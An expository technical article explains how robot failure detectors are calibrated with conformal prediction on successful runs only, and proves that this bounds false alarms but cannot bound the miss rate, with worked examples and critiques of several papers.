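# Why calibrating a robot failure detector on successful runs cannot bound its miss rate

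## How a failure detector is calibrated on successful runs

A runtime failure detector is a program that monitors a robot at work and raises an alarm when the robot appears to be failing. The robot can then stop, back up or wait for a person to take over. The robots discussed here run on a learned policy, which is a neural network that turns observations (camera images and joint positions) into actions. The network is trained on recorded examples, mostly human demonstrations.

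Many developers set a failure detector's alarm threshold using only runs in which the robot succeeded. This limits how often the detector interrupts a robot that is doing fine, but not how often it misses a failure, which would probably matter more to a person standing next to the robot.

A policy of this kind usually predicts a short sequence of future actions, carries out the first few, takes in a new observation and predicts again. One complete attempt at a task, called a rollout or run, ends in success or failure. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, count a run as failed if the robot has not completed the task within a time limit. The most general policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, puts their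 success rates at 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones.

At each step of a run, the detector computes a score, with higher values meant to indicate failure. If the score rises above a threshold, the alarm goes off. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score need not be a probability. A score of 300, for example, can't be interpreted until someone chooses the threshold, and this choice is called calibration.

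### Why developers do without failure data

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons not to build a detector the obvious way, by training a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. One is that failures are diverse, even on a simple job. When one policy in the paper tried to place a square nut on a peg, the nut slipped out of the gripper early in some runs and late in others, came to rest on the peg at various tilts, or never left the table. A developer can hardly list all these failures in advance, and a classifier trained on some kinds may not recognise the rest.

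*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also calls the collection of failures "costly and potentially unsafe". The robot has to drop or hit things to produce the data. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 trajectories to train its failure classifier, which took roughly two hours to gather with an automatic reset between attempts. Collection is harder without that reset, and a robot that has just knocked over a full cup cannot easily reset its own scene. A new task may also call for a new collection.

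By contrast, developers already have data from successful runs. The demonstrations used to train the policy are successes almost by definition, and testing the policy before deployment, under conditions where it should work, produces successful runs too.

### Learning a score, then ranking it

FAIL-Detect, a method from Xu and colleagues, has two stages. The first produces a score from successful data alone. Xu and colleagues tried nine scores, and the one they introduce, logpZO, measures how unfamiliar the current observation is.

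The detector uses a network trained on the demonstrations. In training, the network receives a point on the straight line between an observation O and a random draw Z of Gaussian noise, and it learns to output Z − O, the vector from the observation to the noise. At runtime, the detector feeds the network a new observation and adds the output to that observation. If the observation resembles the demonstrations, the result should be near the origin, where Gaussian noise is densest. If it doesn't, the result tends to be further out, because the network wasn't trained on similar observations. The score is the result's squared distance from the origin.

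A high logpZO score means that the robot's camera images and joint positions are unlike those in the demonstrations. The calculation doesn't refer to the task, so using the score to detect failure assumes that runs that go wrong will tend to look unfamiliar.

The second stage sets the threshold. The developers run the trained policy many times, keep the successful runs and record the score throughout each one. For the peg task in simulation, Xu and colleagues used 898 successful runs of one policy and split them into groups of 269 and 629.

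1. From the 269 runs, compute the average score μ(t) at each moment t. This is the typical course of the score through a successful run.
2. From the same runs, compute a width w(t), which is large at moments when successful runs ordinarily stray far from the average. Xu and colleagues leave the most extreme runs out of this step, and on some tasks with real robots they use a constant width instead.
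3. For each of the other 629 runs, find the largest rise above the average, measured in units of the width: S = max over t of [score(t) − μ(t)] / w(t).
4. Sort the 629 values of S and take the one at the 95th percentile. Call it h. The threshold at time t is then τ(t) = μ(t) + h·w(t).

(In their appendix Xu and colleagues print the difference in step 3 with the opposite sign. That would measure dips below the average, and an upper threshold needs the rises.)

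Step 3 takes the maximum because a single crossing sets off the alarm. Although the threshold varies over time, the alarm goes off at some point in a run exactly when the run's single value S exceeds h. h is chosen so that about 30 of the 629 calibration runs exceed it.

Step 4 uses conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold by ranking a new score among calibration scores. If a new successful run arises in the same way as the 629, its S is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls in the top 5% about 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, so statisticians call the result distribution-free. The developer chooses the percentage, usually written α and commonly set to 0.05. The number of runs can be far smaller than 898. For a towel-folding task on real hardware, Xu and colleagues used 7 successful runs for the average and 23 for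 the ranking.

The older method STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), from Agia and colleagues, uses a different score and a simpler threshold. The score relies on the overlap between successive predictions. In a simulated task where two robot arms close the lids of a box, the policy predicts 16 actions, carries out 4 and predicts again, so each new prediction shares 12 time steps with the previous one. A policy should roughly stick to its plan in familiar situations, so one that keeps switching between planning to pass an obstacle on the left and on the right is probably struggling.

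A single pair of predictions can also differ when nothing is wrong, because these policies choose their actions partly at random and may have two good routes available. STAC therefore samples a batch of predictions at each step (32 for the box task, 256 for tasks with more variety) and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one over the time steps they share. The score is the running total of these distances. Agia and colleagues compute the final totals of 50 successful runs in simulation, or 10 on a real robot, and set one constant threshold at the 95th percentile. Because a distance is never negative, the total never decreases, so the final total is also the highest one and serves as S.

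Constant and time-varying thresholds are both set from successful runs, but the choice between them affects how early an alarm comes and which failures set it off. A running total takes time to reach a constant threshold, and Xu and colleagues found that most of STAC's alarms came after an average successful run would have finished. A time-varying threshold can react sooner, but it assumes that runs line up in time, so that second 10 of one run corresponds to second 10 of another. Seligmann and colleagues reject it for tasks whose run lengths vary a great deal. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses a constant threshold, because a change of conditions can alter the robot's speed.

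It also matters which successes go into the calibration set. To save effort, Agia and colleagues tried calibrating on the human demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs, but this significantly increased false alarms. A policy gets into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and a detector calibrated on the demonstrations flags those situations as failures. The team also reviewed the successful runs by hand and removed those with unacceptable behaviour, such as jittery motion. Keeping a run in which the robot closes the box but damages the lids would make the detector treat damaged lids as normal. They did not screen the test runs this way, and counted any completed task as a success. A nominal rollout, meaning a successful run under the conditions in which the calibration runs were collected, is therefore a somewhat narrower category than a run that completes the task.

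### Training with failures, calibrating without them

The argument that failures are scarce is somewhat weaker for VLAs, at least in simulation. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) ran three VLAs 500 times each on a set of ten simulated tasks, and its reported success rates imply 93, 193 and 231 failures, without anyone having to provoke them. Labelling when each failed run went wrong is laborious, because a person has to go through the videos frame by frame.

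Several VLA detectors learn from such failures. *SAFE* passes the numbers in the VLA's last layer through a small network that outputs the score. Training raises this score on failed runs and lowers it on successful ones. In one version, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the detector adds these up, much as STAC adds up its distances. Ma and colleagues first train their score on rough signs of trouble in the robot's actions, such as freezing or flailing, and then refine it with human labels on the runs whose scores are least certain.

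These detectors' thresholds are based only on successful runs. *SAFE* follows the FAIL-Detect recipe and calculates a time-varying threshold from successful runs held out of training. Those runs come from a set that also contains failed runs, which are used to tune the detector and measure its accuracy but not to calculate the threshold. Ma and colleagues also use held-out successes, as does *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on *SAFE*.

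Training the score and calibrating the threshold are separate steps, and failure data can be used in the first without being used in the second. A score trained on failures may well separate them better from successes. But once training ends, the score is a fixed function, and calibration sets the threshold at a percentile of its values on successful runs. That percentile would be the same whether failed runs scored at twice the threshold or half of it. One-class calibration means setting the threshold from successful runs only, however the score was produced.

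Detectors that combine two scores are also calibrated on successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes one that raises an alarm only when an unfamiliar observation and an uncertain action coincide, with both thresholds calibrated on successful runs. The detector of Seligmann and colleagues raises an alarm when either of its two scores crosses its threshold, and its calibration requires no failures either. Podolinsky and colleagues compare four earlier detectors, including STAC, *SAFE* and *FailureSpot*, and find that all four have a formal guarantee on false alarms but no guarantee on detected failures. They calibrate their own detector's threshold, however, on both failed and successful runs.

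### Counting the errors

A run succeeds or fails, and the detector raises an alarm or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 runs and fails in 100 of them, and suppose the counts come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful runs** | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| **Failed runs** | 60 (detected failures) | 40 (misses) | 100 |

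The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Statisticians call this the type I error rate, or the size of the test. The miss rate, or type II error rate, is the share of failed runs that trigger no alarm, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Power is one minus the miss rate, or 60%. One-class calibration targets the first row of the table, so a developer who chooses α = 0.05 targets about 45 false alarms in 900 successful runs. No step of the procedure controls the second row's split between 60 detected and 40 missed failures.

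The unflagged-failure rate is the share of all runs that fail without triggering an alarm. Here it is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, which equals the failure rate times the miss rate (10% × 40%). It is easy to confuse with the miss rate, and it makes the detector look better than it is whenever the policy rarely fails. If the same detector, with the same miss rate, monitored a policy that fails in 1% of its runs, the unflagged-failure rate would drop to 0.4%. If the robot were moved to unfamiliar tasks where it fails half the time, the rate would be 20%, even if the miss rate stayed at 40%.

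Plain accuracy is no better as a guide. The detector in the table is right in 915 of 1,000 runs, or 91.5%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 90%. Partly for this reason, researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the power and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The detector in the table scores 77.5%, and the one that never raises an alarm scores 50%. Researchers usually call power the "true positive rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate", because they treat a failure as the positive case.

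Papers also differ on what counts as detecting a failure. Agia and colleagues count an alarm at any moment of a failed run, even one after the robot has dropped the object. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the onset of the failure, which a person has to mark. If 20 of the 60 alarms in the table had come after the onset, the stricter count would give a miss rate of 60% instead of 40%.

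## What the false-alarm guarantee says exactly

The 5% false-alarm bound from one-class calibration rests on a theorem about ranks. If a new run is successful and exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that it ever triggers an alarm is at most α, here 5%. Runs are exchangeable when shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent attempts by the same policy under the same conditions are exchangeable.

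### The rule and its proof

Each of the n successful calibration runs has one score S for the whole run. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. A new run triggers an alarm if its score is strictly higher than τ.

To prove the bound, add the new run's score to the list, which makes n + 1 scores, and suppose for now that no two are equal. The new run triggers an alarm exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below its own, which puts it among the n + 1 − k highest scores on the list. Because the runs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places. Therefore

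P(alarm | success) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The last step holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). The bound also holds with ties, because at most n + 1 − k scores on any such list can be strictly higher than k others. Rounding up lowers the false-alarm rate by less than 1/(n + 1), so without ties the rate lies between α − 1/(n + 1) and α.

For the peg task, Xu and colleagues ranked 629 runs, so (n + 1)(1 − α) is 598.5, which rounds up to k = 599. That leaves 30 calibration runs above the threshold, and a new successful run has a 31/630 (4.9%) chance of triggering an alarm.

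*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents the same rule in terms of p-values. A new run's p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is α or less.

The proof does not depend on what the score measures. If a detector drew its score from a random number generator, about 5% of successful runs and about 5% of failed runs would trigger an alarm. Hennhöfer and colleagues note more generally that a score's ability to separate normal from abnormal cases affects power but is not used in the argument for validity.

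The proof requires the developer to fix the score before looking at the calibration runs, so Xu and colleagues compute the average course μ(t) and the width w(t) from a separate group of runs. *SAFE* is less strict and also uses its calibration split to choose the detector's settings. This favors settings that happen to give low scores to the successful runs in that split, so new successful runs may score somewhat higher than the calibration runs. The threshold would then be too low and the false-alarm rate too high.

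### One score for a whole run

A detector checks its score repeatedly during a run, and each check could raise a false alarm. Suppose a developer set a separate 5% threshold for each of 100 time steps. If the steps were independent, a successful run would trigger at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Real steps are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer couldn't work out how much lower from the 5% per-step rate alone.

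Taking the maximum over time avoids this problem. Both FAIL-Detect and STAC raise an alarm during a run if and only if the run's value S is too high. The rank argument therefore needs only one number per run, so the steps within a run can be correlated in any way. Agia and colleagues give the same reason for calibrating STAC on whole runs.

The 5% false-alarm rate is per successful run, so a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day raises about 10 false alarms a day.

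### Nineteen runs and an average

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to four tasks modelled on surgery: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt on real hardware. It calibrates on only 19 successful runs per task, with α = 0.05. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the largest of the 19 calibration scores. A new successful run scores higher than all 19 with probability 1/20, or 5%.

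The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have collected. But the developer collects only one set and keeps the resulting threshold. That threshold has its own true false-alarm rate p, the share of all future successful runs that would score above it.

We can work out how p varies from one calibration set to another. For each calibration run, take the probability that a new successful run would score higher. If the runs are independent and their scores have a continuous distribution, these 19 probabilities are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The largest score has the smallest of these probabilities, and that smallest probability is p. It exceeds a value x only if all 19 do, so

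P(p > x) = (1 − x)^19.

Statisticians call this the Beta(1, 19) distribution. Its mean is 1/20, as the theorem requires, but its spread is wide:

- p is above 5% with probability 0.95^19, or about 38%.
- p is above 10% with probability 0.9^19, or about 13.5%.
- p is above 20% with probability 0.8^19, or about 1.4%.

So roughly one developer in seven who follows this procedure correctly ends up with a detector that interrupts more than 10% of successful runs. Running the robot longer doesn't average this out, because the threshold stays the same. Statisticians call the 5% guarantee marginal, as opposed to calibration-conditional, which would mean it held for the particular calibration runs the developer collected. Agia and colleagues note in their appendix that their guarantee is marginal.

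More calibration runs narrow the spread of p. In general, p follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. For the 629 runs of the peg task, this gives a mean of 4.9% and a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for 19 runs.

A developer can get a calibration-conditional guarantee by collecting 59 successful runs and setting the threshold at their largest score. The chance that p exceeds 5% is then 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The ordinary rule would set a lower threshold, at the third-largest score, and raising the threshold can only let more failures through.

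The test results of Huang and colleagues are consistent with the guarantee. They tested each task on 20 more successful runs. Their own score, computed from the robot's wrist camera, gave no false alarms on three tasks and 2 in 20 on the ring task. A rival score, based on the same model's prediction error, gave 4 in 20 on the tissue task. That 20% rate is consistent with a 5% guarantee because, with 19 calibration runs and 20 test runs, four or more false alarms occur about 6% of the time even when every assumption holds. The team tried dozens of combinations of score, camera and task, so one such result is not surprising.

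They also calibrated the wrist camera and a fixed camera separately, each to a 5% false-alarm rate. If the robot stops when either camera raises an alarm, the false-alarm bound for the pair is 10%, because the two sets of false alarms might not overlap. The observed rate for the pair was 2.5%. A detector that requires both scores to cross their thresholds stays within 5%.

### Fewer than nineteen runs

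With 18 calibration runs, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 18.05, which rounds up to k = 19, but there is no 19th score. The largest score is too low a threshold, because a new successful run scores higher than all 18 with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. Only an infinite threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% for every possible score distribution.

A detector with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is zero, so the guarantee holds, and it misses every failure.

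One conformal routine on docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, returns infinity when k exceeds n, and a code comment describes this as conservative. Huang and colleagues exclude this case by requiring α to be at least 1/(n + 1), so they needed at least 19 runs at 5%.

In five of the eight hardware configurations that Xu and colleagues list, only 12 to 18 runs were available for the ranking step. The detectors still raised alarms because the paper's appendix defines the threshold h as the plain (1 − α)-quantile of the scores, without the n + 1. If the quantile has to be one of the scores, the plain 95% quantile of 12 to 18 scores is the largest score. Agia and colleagues use the n + 1 in their proof, but their main text describes a plain quantile. With the 10 runs they collected on a real robot, the formula in the proof gives an infinite threshold at α = 5%. Their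 detector caught 80% of the failures when the real robot pushed a chair, so its threshold must have been finite.

The table compares the two rules at α = 0.05. The plain percentile here is the smallest calibration score with at least 95% of the scores at or below it. The rates are averages over calibration sets, assuming no tied scores.

| Calibration runs | Where | Threshold and false-alarm rate with n + 1 | Threshold and false-alarm rate with the plain percentile |
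|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agia and colleagues, real robot | infinite, 0% | largest score, 9.1% |
| 12 | Xu and colleagues, cleaning up a spill | infinite, 0% | largest score, 7.7% |
| 18 | Xu and colleagues, cleaning up a spill | infinite, 0% | largest score, 5.3% |
| 19 | Huang and colleagues | largest score, 5.0% | largest score, 5.0% |
| 23 | Xu and colleagues, folding a towel | largest score, 4.2% | second-largest, 8.3% |
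| 50 | Agia and colleagues, simulation | second-largest, 3.9% | third-largest, 5.9% |
| 629 | Xu and colleagues, peg task | 599th of 629, 4.9% | 598th of 629, 5.1% |

Some software computes percentiles by interpolating between neighbouring scores, which would lower the threshold and raise the rates in the last column further. But Xu and colleagues report that on their real tasks the threshold stayed constant for values of α at the low end of the range from 0.01 to 0.1, as expected if the rule returns the largest score each time.

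With the largest of 12 scores as the threshold, the false-alarm rate averages 1/13, or 7.7%, so it would be more accurate to describe the detector as calibrated at 1/13 than at 5%. The spread is a bigger problem than the higher average, because the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% with probability 0.9^12, or 28%.

### What the 5% is conditional on

The theorem bounds the probability of an alarm given that the run would succeed if the robot were left alone. In deployment, nobody knows during a run whether it will succeed, and if an alarm stops the robot, nobody can find out. Researchers therefore record complete runs first and apply the detector to the recordings afterwards.

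Exchangeability is the more easily broken condition. Agia and colleagues tested three detectors that score how unfamiliar an observation looks, with thresholds set from successful runs. When the robot closed boxes of the usual size, the detectors raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful runs. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three detectors flagged every successful run. The false-alarm rate of STAC, which compares the policy's successive plans, rose only from 6% to 7%. The theorem doesn't cover any of the results on unfamiliar boxes, so STAC's stability there is an empirical finding about its score.

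Xu and colleagues saw something similar on real hardware when they crumpled the towel before the robot folded it, or used a towel of a new colour for the spill task. With thresholds from the original conditions, most of their detectors flagged many of the successful runs, in some cases nearly all. They then recalibrated on successes from the new conditions. This makes exchangeability plausible again, but it requires first collecting those successes in a setting where the policy succeeds less often.

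The same problem arises whenever a VLA takes on a new task. *SAFE* calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on unfamiliar ones. The share of successful runs without an alarm stayed close to 1 − α on two of its five combinations of model and benchmark, and fell below that on the other three. *SAFE* attributes the shortfall to a difference between the calibration and test distributions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests only under changed conditions. It calibrates on 50 successes under the original conditions for each of four groups of tasks in a standard benchmark. The false-alarm theorem does not apply to its simulated tests, 6,000 attempts across all four groups, because they have moved objects, altered scenes or altered object appearance.

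A developer can also break exchangeability by filtering the calibration set. If they remove jerky but successful runs, as Agia and colleagues did, the bound applies only to new successes that would have passed the same filter.

Even when the condition holds, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over the mix of runs that the calibration set represents. If a robot attempts ten tasks equally often and succeeds equally often at each, the detector could have a 50% false-alarm rate on one task and zero on the other nine, and still average 5%. Calibrating each task separately, as Huang and colleagues do, rules this out but requires at least 19 successful runs per task.

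### The reversed probability

*SAFE* correctly states that the score of a new successful run stays within the band for the whole run with probability 1 − α. It then concludes that, conversely, if a score leaves the band, "we can declare a failure with nominal confidence 1−α".

On a charitable reading this is testing jargon. Statisticians do speak of rejecting a hypothesis at 95% confidence, meaning only that they used a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that an alarm is right 95% of the time, and this doesn't follow. The theorem bounds P(alarm | success). The sentence appears to be about P(failure | alarm), which also depends on the failure rate f and on the power:

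P(failure | alarm) = f × power / [f × power + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate].

In the invented example of 1,000 runs, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 60 of its 105 alarms came in failed runs, so 57% of its alarms were correct. If the policy failed in only 1% of its runs, about 11% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a detector that caught every failure would be right in 95% of its alarms only if the policy failed in at least 49% of its runs. One of the VLAs in *SAFE* succeeds in 85.2% of its runs on the main simulated benchmark. At the same false-alarm rate, alarms for that policy could be right at most 78% of the time. A false-alarm rate well below 5% would raise that limit, but the detector would still have to catch failures, and calibration on successful runs doesn't ensure that it does.

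Agia and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that a low false-alarm rate means "any warnings are likely failures". Their results include a counterexample. In a task where the robot covers an object, the policy succeeded in 98% of runs under familiar conditions. STAC caught all the failures and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes, but failures were so rare that only about one warning in four came from a failed run.

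Hennhöfer and colleagues distinguish the two quantities. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, and a different method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is designed to control it. The procedure takes a batch of m runs, sorts their p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m. It then flags the k runs with the smallest p-values.

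This suits a review of finished runs better than a live alarm, and it needs far more calibration data. With 19 calibration runs no p-value can be below 0.05, so in a batch of 100 runs at α = 0.05 the procedure would flag either all 100 or none. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe versions that decide run by run as more conservative. A detector that never raises an alarm has a false discovery rate of zero, so controlling this rate doesn't limit misses either.

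## Why successful runs cannot reveal the miss rate

A detector can satisfy the false-alarm guarantee and still miss every failure. The simplest example is a detector that never raises an alarm, which the conformal rule produces when there are too few calibration runs. A detector with a finite threshold can also raise no alarms. In their real-robot results, Xu and colleagues list the detection time as "NaN" for any detector that flagged none of the test runs.

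A detector that raises alarms at random with probability α also satisfies the guarantee, but it misses a fraction 1 − α of failures, which is 95% when α = 0.05.

A score computed from the robot's behaviour can do worse than chance. Agia and colleagues tested one based on how widely the policy's sampled actions vary. When the task was to cover an object, the detector flagged 23% of the successful runs and none of the failed ones. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 23% of the failures.

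Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set out to bound misses rather than false alarms. They point out that a system that always warns meets any target for the miss rate, so they also measure how often their system warns needlessly. One-class calibration bounds only false alarms, and a detector that never warns meets any target for those. However, a developer who has only successful runs can't measure how often the detector misses a failure.

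### Two workshops with the same successes

Even if nobody would deploy a random detector, the calibration runs can't show that a sensible score does much better, though it may.

The nominal law P0 is the probability distribution of successful runs, and the failure law Q is the distribution of failed runs. Suppose successful runs of the peg task always score between 10 and 50 on some detector. The developer records 19 of them and sets the threshold at the largest score, so the threshold will also be between 10 and 50.

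Now imagine two workshops that have the same detector and the same P0 but different failures:

- In the loud workshop, the robot always fails by dropping the nut and thrashing about. Every failed run scores 80, so the detector catches them all and the miss rate is 0.
- In the quiet workshop, the robot always fails by setting the nut down neatly beside the peg. Every failed run scores 5, so the detector catches none of them and the miss rate is 1.

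The developer sees 19 successful runs in either workshop. Because P0 is the same in both, any given set of 19 runs is equally likely in either, so any calculation on those runs gives each possible answer with the same probability. If a formula gives "at most 20% missed" for nine in ten calibration sets from the loud workshop, it also does so for nine in ten sets from the quiet one, where the true miss rate is 100%.

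The argument applies to any calculation, even a large neural network that processes every video frame of the successful runs. It requires only that the calculation's input have the same distribution in both workshops.

The same reasoning appears in the theory of out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising inputs from an unfamiliar distribution after seeing examples only from a familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that without restrictions on the two distributions, too many different pairs fit the same sample, and a single rule may not do well on all of them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove related impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They show that guarantees for out-of-distribution detection can't hold for every distribution of the data,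 as they can in ordinary supervised learning, and that learning is possible only under special conditions. These results matter here because Xu and colleagues explicitly treat failure detection as out-of-distribution detection.

### A valid bound is almost always 1

The two workshops show that no formula can tell a miss rate of 0 from a miss rate of 1 using successful runs alone. Nor can a formula give the developer a cautious upper bound that is usually too high but sometimes informative.

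Suppose the developer calculates a number U from successful runs and claims that the miss rate is at most U. If, for every failure law Q, this claim holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs (a typical δ is 0.05), then U equals 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.

The claim has three premises. The developer calculates both the threshold τ and the bound U from successful runs only. The bound has to hold for every Q, because the developer wants to assume nothing about failures. And a failed run could in principle have any score, including a very low one. (For a time-varying threshold, take S as the score and h as the threshold.)

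The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a score s0 so low that τ is at or above s0 with probability 1. In the workshops, s0 = 10 works. For STAC, s0 = 0 works, because its running total of distances is never negative and its threshold is one of those totals or infinity.
2. Let Q put all its mass at or below s0. Every failed run then scores at or below the threshold and triggers no alarm, so the true miss rate is 1.
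3. The developer's claim has to hold for this Q too. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, U is at least 1. A miss rate can't exceed 1, so we can cap U there and say that it equals 1.
4. The distribution of U depends only on P0, not on Q. So U equals 1 with the same probability under the actual failure law, even if the detector in fact catches every failure.

The fourth step makes the result apply to good detectors as well as bad ones. In the loud workshop the true miss rate is 0, but a developer using a valid bound has to report a bound of 100% for at least 95% of the possible calibration sets.

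Some scores, such as the logarithm of a probability density, have no lowest value. There may then be no s0 that satisfies the first step exactly, but for any η > 0 the developer can find an s0 such that τ is below s0 with probability at most η. The remaining steps show that U equals 1 with probability at least 1 − δ − η. Because this holds for every η > 0, the probability is at least 1 − δ, as before.

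The theorem allows U to be below 1 with probability δ. A developer could therefore draw a random number and report an upper bound of 0 on the miss rate in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest. This bound is valid at δ = 0.05 for every Q, but its value does not depend on the detector.

The false-alarm guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. Calibrating on successful runs cannot give a useful guarantee of this kind for misses. Suppose a developer claims that, for every Q, a new failed run goes unflagged with probability at most b, averaged over calibration sets. Under the Q from the proof, this probability is 1, so b must be 1.

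The detector that raises random alarms is an exception, because it violates the third premise. Its score doesn't depend on the run, so no failure law can lower the scores of failed runs. Its miss rate is 95% whatever the failures look like, so 95% is a valid bound. A developer could add random alarms in 5% of runs to a real detector and claim the same bound, but this would interrupt 5% of successful runs for no reason. No detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can guarantee a lower miss rate, because failures might look exactly like successes to the robot's sensors, in which case the detector would flag both equally often.

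### Methods that bound misses, without any failures

Some conformal methods bound misses by calibrating on failures. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) calculates one threshold from normal examples to limit false alarms and another from labelled anomalies to limit misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares its warning system with standard classifiers, which gave no control over the miss rate until the team calibrated the classifiers' alarm thresholds on 10 unsafe trajectories.

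If such a method gets no failures, it can only produce a detector that always warns. When there are too few anomalies, the optimisation in *PAC-Wrap* falls back on a trivial threshold at which the method can't clear any input as normal. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, describe the same behaviour in classifiers that calibrate a separate threshold for each class. For a class with no calibration examples, the standard method sets an infinite threshold, so it can never rule that class out. If it were calibrated only on a robot's successful runs, it would include "failure" among the possible outcomes of every run.

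Octadion and colleagues find a way to give an unseen class its own threshold. They fit a regression on the classes that have calibration examples, predicting each class's threshold from the trained classifier's weights, and then apply it to the classes without examples. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes, this raised the coverage of the worst-covered unseen class by 0.058.

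A robot developer can't easily copy this. The regression uses nine descriptors of each class, and the experiments need at least 11 classes with calibration data, while one-class calibration has only one. Even on ImageNet, the proven guarantee is an average over the classes that supplied calibration data, and the improvement on unseen classes was found by experiment. The team could measure that improvement only because they had hidden those classes' examples during calibration and still had labelled images to test on.

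### More calibration runs

Calibrating on 19,000 successful runs instead of 19 would give a developer better control over false alarms, but it would not reveal the miss rate. Agia and colleagues recommend a larger calibration set when a developer wants a stronger guarantee on the false-alarm rate. With 19,000 runs, that rate would be very close to 5% for nearly every calibration set.

The theorem holds for any number of successful runs. With unlimited successful runs, the developer would know P0 exactly and could place the threshold at its true 95th percentile. But the loud and quiet workshops have the same P0, so the developer still couldn't tell which one the robot is in.

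In their surgical-robot experiments, Huang and colleagues used 76 successful runs for calibration. They also recorded 320 failed runs, with 10 or 20 for each way of failing, to measure how many failures their detectors caught. They could not have measured this with successful runs, however many they added.

Even if no recording of a failed run is identical to a recording of a successful one, successful runs aren't enough in general to map out the region where failures can't be. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this even for an algorithm with no limit on how many familiar examples it can collect before it settles on a rule. After any finite number of examples, infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions still fit the data, and they differ in the places where no example has yet appeared. The result changes under some added assumptions, such as a known minimum distance between familiar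 and unfamiliar inputs, but that is an assumption about failures. The minimum distance would also have to hold for the detector's score, and two very different recordings can have the same score.

### A larger α

Raising α lowers the threshold, and a lower threshold catches at least as many failures. A developer who worries more about misses than interruptions might therefore accept a false-alarm rate of 20% or even 50%. This is reasonable, but it doesn't bound the miss rate.

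With 19 calibration runs, setting α = 0.5 puts the threshold at the tenth-smallest score, and the detector interrupts half of all successful runs. Setting α = 0.95 lowers the threshold to the smallest score, and the detector interrupts 95% of them. It still misses every failure in the quiet workshop, because failed runs score 5 and successful runs score at least 10. Only α = 1 eliminates the misses, and it makes the detector raise an alarm in every run.

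For each value of α in between, the developer knows roughly how many more successful runs the lower threshold will interrupt. The developer can't tell from the calibration data how many more failures it will catch, which could be most of them or none, and so has to choose α without knowing whether the extra interruptions are worthwhile.

### A better score

Better scores do catch more failures. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores and found that logpZO and one other learned score were the most accurate overall. To find this out, they used about 2,000 test runs per simulated setting and 50 per setting on real robots, and these runs included failures. (They left STAC out of the tests on real robots because it was too slow.)

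In a test on only successful runs under familiar conditions, each of the nine detectors would have raised an alarm in about 5% of runs, so the best score would have looked no different from the worst. Calling a score "better" is a claim about how failed runs score, and therefore about Q. The calibration runs can't support that claim, although the developer may have other good reasons to believe it.

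A single score has a further limit, however carefully it is designed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof that, for almost any score, some different distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores.

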